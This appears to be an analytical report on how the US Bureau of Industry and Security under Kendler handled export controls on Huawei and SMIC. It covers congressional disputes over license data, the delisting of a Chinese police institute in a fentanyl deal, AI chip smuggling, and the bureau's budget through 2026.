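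In May 2024, the Commerce Department revoked some of the licenses that let suppliers sell to Huawei. Intel and Qualcomm disclosed that they had lost permission to sell Huawei certain chips, including Qualcomm's 4G products. A month earlier, Huawei had angered Republicans by releasing a laptop with a new Intel processor. Until the revocations, American firms could still sell Huawei modern processors under license, so Kendler's claim of "absolutely no advanced technology" is true only if "advanced" excludes those processors.

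The revocations met part of one of the seven demands but didn't affect SMIC's machines. In a letter that November, McCaul was still asking Estevez to inspect every SMIC facility in China, and to pause the company's licenses if Beijing refused a full audit. He called the progress at SMIC South a "smoking gun" for a violation. He also argued that BIS had probably approved enough licenses for SMIC to stockpile what it needed. That weakens his case for a violation, because the stockpile would explain at least some of the progress.

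### Huawei's AI chips by late 2026

McCaul's letter covered AI chips as well as phones. He cited industry experts who thought that SMIC might soon produce more than a million of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips, which compete with Nvidia's. The US government's estimate was far lower. Jeffrey Kessler, who had succeeded Estevez, told Congress on June 12, 2025 that Huawei would be able to make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year, most of them for customers in China. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that he also warned against "a false sense of security" because China was "catching up quickly."

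Kessler's figure was a forecast for one year, and the experts McCaul cited had given no date, so the two claims don't necessarily conflict. Huawei's output is also an imperfect measure of SMIC's ability. Reuters had reported in October 2024 that a Huawei product contained a chip made by TSMC.

The evidence from 2026 is mostly about sales and market share and includes no count comparable to the 200,000. Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that by June, Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, were set to dominate China's market for AI servers. In her December 2023 testimony, Kendler had cited Cambricon's addition to the Entity List a year earlier as an example of BIS acting against Chinese AI companies. Huawei's Eric Xu said in the autumn that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*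 (2026). Xu was relying on Huawei's own data, and the company acknowledged that Nvidia's share was hard to establish.

Huawei's gains are real, but market share is a misleading measure of whether the controls worked. American restrictions and Beijing's push for self-reliance drove Nvidia out of much of the Chinese market. Huawei could lead the remaining market without making many more chips or matching the quality of Nvidia's.

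Huawei's chip technology has continued to advance. In September 2026, Huawei presented its Ascend 960, due on the market in 2027, and the company now has memory of its own design. Its chips still trail Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Peddie (2026) wrote in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that the version for training AI models is coming three quarters earlier than planned, but Huawei admits that it can't make enough chips to meet demand. Limits on SMIC's equipment are a plausible reason for the shortage, though demand for AI chips has grown so fast that Huawei might be short of them even without the controls.

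## Disputes over disclosure, a delisted police institute and the bureau's budget

Members of Congress needed BIS's data to judge its licensing, and Republicans said the bureau was withholding it. In a January letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, McCaul (2023) accused BIS of failing in its "legal obligation" to produce records. He had first requested them in November 2020, when Trump was still president. He wanted a quarterly list of applications under the Entity List and several related rules, showing the seller, item, buyer, value and decision. He also asked which departments were involved, which cases went to the Operating Committee and why, and what site inspections found.

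| Date | Request | What BIS had provided by January 2023, according to McCaul |
|---|---|---|
| November 9, 2020 | License data every three months | Data on Huawei and SMIC only, in May 2021 |
| March 18, 2021 | All license decisions for SMIC | Nothing |
| August 6, 2021 | Entity List review of Honor, Huawei's former phone business, and a briefing | A letter of just over one page, no briefing |
| March 17, 2022 | Monthly SMIC decisions and information on BIS's capacity to enforce its rules | A two-page letter, no license data |
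| July 24, 2022 | Written answers after a hearing with Estevez | Nothing |
| November 1, 2022 | Documents on the October 2022 chip rules | A two-page letter and 13 letters telling companies that particular exports needed a license |

The Export Control Reform Act requires BIS to keep license applications and decisions from the public unless the commerce secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest. But BIS must give the information it obtains to a congressional committee with jurisdiction if the chairman or the senior minority member asks. The committee can't publish confidential material unless its full membership decides that withholding it is against the national interest, which is why the Foreign Affairs Committee voted in 2021 before releasing the Huawei and SMIC figures.

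McCaul was the committee's senior Republican in 2020 and its chairman by 2023, and both roles entitled him to request information. He had a strong claim to the license applications. It is less clear that the law entitled him to an account of how the departments had reached each decision, and the law did not entitle him to a briefing. Three of the six requests came before Kendler took office.

In July 2024, Kendler told senators that BIS had "issues in providing answers to the Hill in a timely way" because it lacked modern computer systems. According to her written statement in the Senate Banking Committee record, the main licensing system dated from 2006 and the enforcement system from 2008.

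Kendler wasn't responding to McCaul's list, and her explanation fits only part of it. Old software could make it slow to assemble detailed data on thousands of applications every quarter. But BIS had compiled the Huawei and SMIC figures in 2021, so it's hard to see why it couldn't later produce the licensing decisions for SMIC alone. Answering written questions from members of Congress doesn't usually require a new database either. Kendler answered the ones that Sherrod Brown and Tim Scott sent after the July 2024 hearing, and her replies fill about 24 pages of the published record. The Defense Department's witness had not answered Scott's questions in time for publication.

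### The police institute and fentanyl

The Institute of Forensic Science, part of China's Ministry of Public Security, dominated Kendler's December 2023 hearing before Brian Mast's subcommittee. BIS had put the institute on the Entity List in May 2020, citing its complicity in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. BIS removed it in November 2023, around the time President Biden met Xi Jinping in San Francisco. In return, the administration wanted China's help in stopping the flow of chemicals that Mexican cartels use to make fentanyl.

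Neither Kendler nor Axelrod argued that the institute had reformed. Kendler acknowledged the bargain, telling the subcommittee that the listing was "inhibiting the counter narcotics action that we thought was necessary," according to WTTL. Axelrod said more explicitly that some delistings depend on whether the party has changed its behavior, but that this one depended more on other factors.

Mast doubted that China would keep its side of the deal. Cory Mills, a Florida Republican, asked why the administration had agreed to it. Kendler told him that the president was not involved and that the four departments had decided unanimously before the Biden-Xi meeting, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *China's Offer To Fight Fentanyl Market Dubious, House Foreign Affairs Chair Says*. The coalition, an advocacy group for American producers, also reported that neither official could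 describe the institute's abuses or say what goods the listing had kept from it.

Jason Crow of Colorado, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, defended Kendler. He said the United States did not acquiesce to other countries' requests, and she agreed. That answer is hard to reconcile with her account of the deal. China wanted the institute off the list, and the administration removed it to get something in return. This was a concession, even if she could have defended it as a good trade.

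Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked for measurable evidence that China was acting against the chemical sellers. Axelrod said it was too early to judge, though some companies had stopped operating. Moran replied that the United States had given China what it wanted before seeing results. Axelrod disagreed, saying China had taken noticeable steps before the delisting. If Axelrod was right, Moran's objection is weaker, but a few closed companies would still be little evidence of lasting cooperation.

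The subject came up again on January 17, 2024, before the House subcommittee on the Indo-Pacific. Its chair, Young Kim of California, asked exactly when the departments had made their decision. Kendler said the timing was part of the interagency process and offered to answer later, as far as the law allowed. A month earlier, however, she had reportedly told Mills that the decision came before the presidents met. Kim said that human rights "should not be a bargaining chip" for high-level meetings with Beijing.

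Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, asked whether the State Department had directed BIS to make the decision. He said he wasn't suggesting that it was Kendler's or even Estevez's. Kendler answered that each department on the End-User Review Committee had an equal vote, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee transcript. Barr concluded that Commerce was "equally culpable." Kendler, whose grandparent had survived the Holocaust, replied that preventing abuses and preventing fentanyl deaths were both deeply important to the administration.

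Barr then asked what the United States had received in return. Kendler said Commerce had been "comfortable taking the step" because of the fentanyl threat, but left the question of results to Eliot Kang of the State Department. Kang described increased Chinese enforcement and new rules on the chemicals. Barr objected to making concessions up front and said Washington should impose sanctions instead. When Kendler said that protecting national security sometimes requires tradeoffs, Barr disagreed that this case required one.

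Barr was right about the vote, since removals must be unanimous and Commerce could have stopped the delisting by itself. Each department is therefore answerable for its own consent, even if another department proposed the deal. Kendler could reasonably decline to describe private discussions or speak for the State Department. But she could still have explained what evidence persuaded Commerce that the trade was worthwhile, and she said little about that in either hearing.

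WTTL traced the deal to talks between Beijing and the departments of Justice and Homeland Security, neither of which has a seat on the committee. If WTTL is right, Kendler was also in the awkward position of defending a deal that others had largely negotiated and whose benefits her bureau had no good way to measure.

Two months after the delisting, neither side could show what the move had achieved. Kim said local police in Orange County were seeing more fentanyl come across the southern border, but those drugs could have entered the supply chain before the delisting. Kang also pointed to this delay. The administration kept some leverage because adding a party to the list takes only a majority vote. But Moran was willing to bet that the departments would never relist the institute, even if shipments didn't fall.

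### Kennedy and the smuggled chips

Kendler also faced questions about her colleagues' work at BIS. At the Senate Banking hearing on July 25, 2024, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked why the government was "allowing" Nvidia's restricted AI chips to be sold to China. He cited a Wall Street Journal report that identified 70 distributors offering the chips. He said some would sell entire servers, with eight chips each, for about $300,000. He also cited a median estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that 12,500 restricted chips had reached China.

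The 12,500 chips would fill about 1,560 servers, which would cost roughly $470 million in total at the price Kennedy gave. The number of chips was an estimate, not a count of shipments.

Kendler said she wasn't familiar with the website Kennedy cited and couldn't speak to the report. "Any diversion of our controls would be a matter for export enforcement," she said, adding that BIS was tracking it closely. Kennedy asked more than once whether she had known about the distributors before that day. She answered that illicit networks appear when controls are effective, and offered to connect him with the enforcement team. When he asked whether she talked to that team, she said she did.

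Kennedy's first question blurred the difference between licensing and smuggling. Kendler's staff could refuse every application for a restricted chip and still not stop a seller who never applied. She was right that investigations belonged to Axelrod, but smuggling was partly her concern too. She wrote the rules, which BIS had extended to more countries in October 2023 partly to stop chips from reaching China indirectly. She also told Kennedy that BIS would put such distributors on the Entity List, a process her side of the bureau helped to run.

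She also should have been better prepared. Kennedy had raised the matter in a July 8 letter to Raimondo, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China's Evasion of Chip Controls Is 'Disturbing,' Senator Says* (2024), so the Commerce Department had more than two weeks to brief Kendler. The previous December, the Coalition for a Prosperous America had paraphrased her as telling Mast that AI chips were not leaving the United States. If she put it that broadly, the smuggling reports contradicted her.

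Brown, the committee's chairman, said such cases were one reason BIS needed more funds. Kennedy replied, "I don't think they need more money." He thought the bureau needed people who talked to each other and read the newspaper. He had a point about Kendler's preparation, since knowing about a prominent news story doesn't require a larger budget. But the bureau would need staff to investigate 70 distributors, many of them perhaps overseas.

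BIS had few enforcement staff. Kendler put the number of agents at 150. In September 2024, Axelrod said that about 11 officers were stationed overseas and that the bureau sometimes sent agents from the United States to carry out checks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Wish List Includes More Agents Overseas, Better Analytical Tools, Official Says* (2024). In early 2022, the bureau had nine officers abroad, two of them in China. McCaul, one of the bureau's harshest critics, had cited that figure when he questioned whether BIS could enforce its rules.

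### Kendler's case for more money

Kendler told the July 2024 hearing that BIS's inflation-adjusted budget had been essentially flat for about a decade. Congress gave the bureau $191 million in both fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2024. In her written statement, she contrasted the flat budget with the growth in the bureau's work.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total US exports | 2013 | 2023 | up about 28% |
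| Exports under BIS licenses | 2013 | 2023 | up about 222% |
| License applications a year | just under 26,000 in 2013 | more than 42,000 in recent years | up a little over 60% |
| Average review time, China | about 76 days in 2021 | about 92 days in 2023 | up 21% |
| BIS budget | $191 million in fiscal 2023 | $191 million in fiscal 2024 | none |

The workload had clearly grown, but Kendler exaggerated when she wrote that applications had "nearly doubled." Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Lawmakers Call for Significant Increase to BIS Funding* quotes Raimondo going further, saying BIS had "twice as many licensing requests" as a decade earlier on the same budget. Chinese cases made up only about 11 percent of applications in 2023, and their number was falling, so they did not explain the recent volume.

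Kendler's argument was stronger when she talked about complexity. Advanced electronics are harder to assess than many other exports, and one Chinese application can require research into several companies. But she cited the longer review times in one part of her statement as evidence that BIS was careful with China, and in another as evidence that it was overstretched. Both could be true, but a senator can't tell from the average review time alone how much of the wait came from careful analysis and how much from a shortage of staff.

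Kendler told senators that her "one ask" would be for roughly $100 million to modernize the bureau's computers, a sum equal to more than half of its annual budget. She wanted the new systems to combine government and commercial data during license reviews and to help trace goods that passed through several buyers. BIS (2024) had included system modernization in its fiscal 2025 budget request, which she called a "downpayment" on what the bureau needed.

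In July she also asked for authority to bring in highly qualified technical specialists temporarily. The previous December, when Crow asked what BIS would do with more resources, she had said she would start with the international policy office and analysts of emerging technologies. She also wanted more licensing staff, so that BIS could decide faster without lowering its standards, and better access to foreign-language sources on how rival governments were investing.

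Testimony at the same hearing from Paul Rosen of the Treasury Department offered some support for her case. Rosen helped run the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign purchases of American companies. He said that Congress's dedicated funding was paying for modern computer systems, data and training. In 2023 the committee cleared 66 percent of cases in the first 30 or 45 days, up from 58 percent in 2022. This was the kind of improvement Kendler was hoping for, but investment screening is different work from licensing exports, and Rosen couldn't show that the money caused the improvement.

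### The proposed cut and the agents

In December 2023, Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked how a 40 percent cut to the Commerce Department's budget, which Republicans had proposed, would affect BIS. The bureau replied that returning to fiscal 2022 funding would "cut 10% of our agents." A spending law for Ukraine had paid for 14 new special agents and ten new intelligence analysts and support staff, and their cost had become part of the bureau's regular 2023 budget.

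WTTL attributed this answer to Kendler, but Axelrod may have given it. He ran the agents, and his opening remarks, *Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod* (Axelrod, 2023), were about enforcing the controls. Kendler's other answers on resources that day concerned licensing and technical analysis. Unless the hearing's recording confirms who spoke, it's safer to treat the quotation as the bureau's position than as Kendler's own words.

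The figure is plausible, since 14 agents would be about 9 percent of a force of 150. But the answer was about a return to 2022 funding, not a 40 percent cut. The budget had also increased before the two flat years at $191 million.

Some witnesses at a House subcommittee hearing in May 2023 thought BIS needed a different approach to deciding applications more than it needed resources, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs More Resources, 'Culture Shift,' House Subcommittee Hears* (2023). One of them, former acting BIS head Nazak Nikakhtar, said the bureau's enforcement officials took a harder line on security while its licensing officials were "pro-business." McCaul even asked whether Commerce should keep its leading role in export controls.

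Nikakhtar and Kendler address different problems. More engineers would help BIS understand what a machine can do, but the government would still have to decide how much risk to accept in selling it to China. The government could adopt a stricter policy without waiting for new computers, but BIS would still need people to find the companies that broke it. Some problems would remain even with both changes. For example, extra inspectors in China would still have needed Beijing's permission to make their checks.

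### Funding after Kendler

In March 2025, two months after Kendler left, the Trump administration cut BIS's funding by $20 million, about a tenth of its 2024 budget. Six Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee asked whether it planned to shrink the workforce, according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Senators Criticize Administration's BIS Funding Cut* (2025). In a letter to BIS on July 27, 2026, the committee raised staffing and enforcement, and noted that Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, had used the law's disclosure provision four days earlier to demand information about chip enforcement.

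By then the administration was asking for far more money than Kendler had requested. President Trump's fiscal 2027 request would raise BIS's enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million and add 370 enforcement positions, according to Torres Trade Law. Enforcement alone would receive over $100 million more than Congress had given all of BIS in 2024. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, argued that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. The request also included money for Kendler's old side of the bureau to hire specialized engineers and technical experts, much as she had asked.
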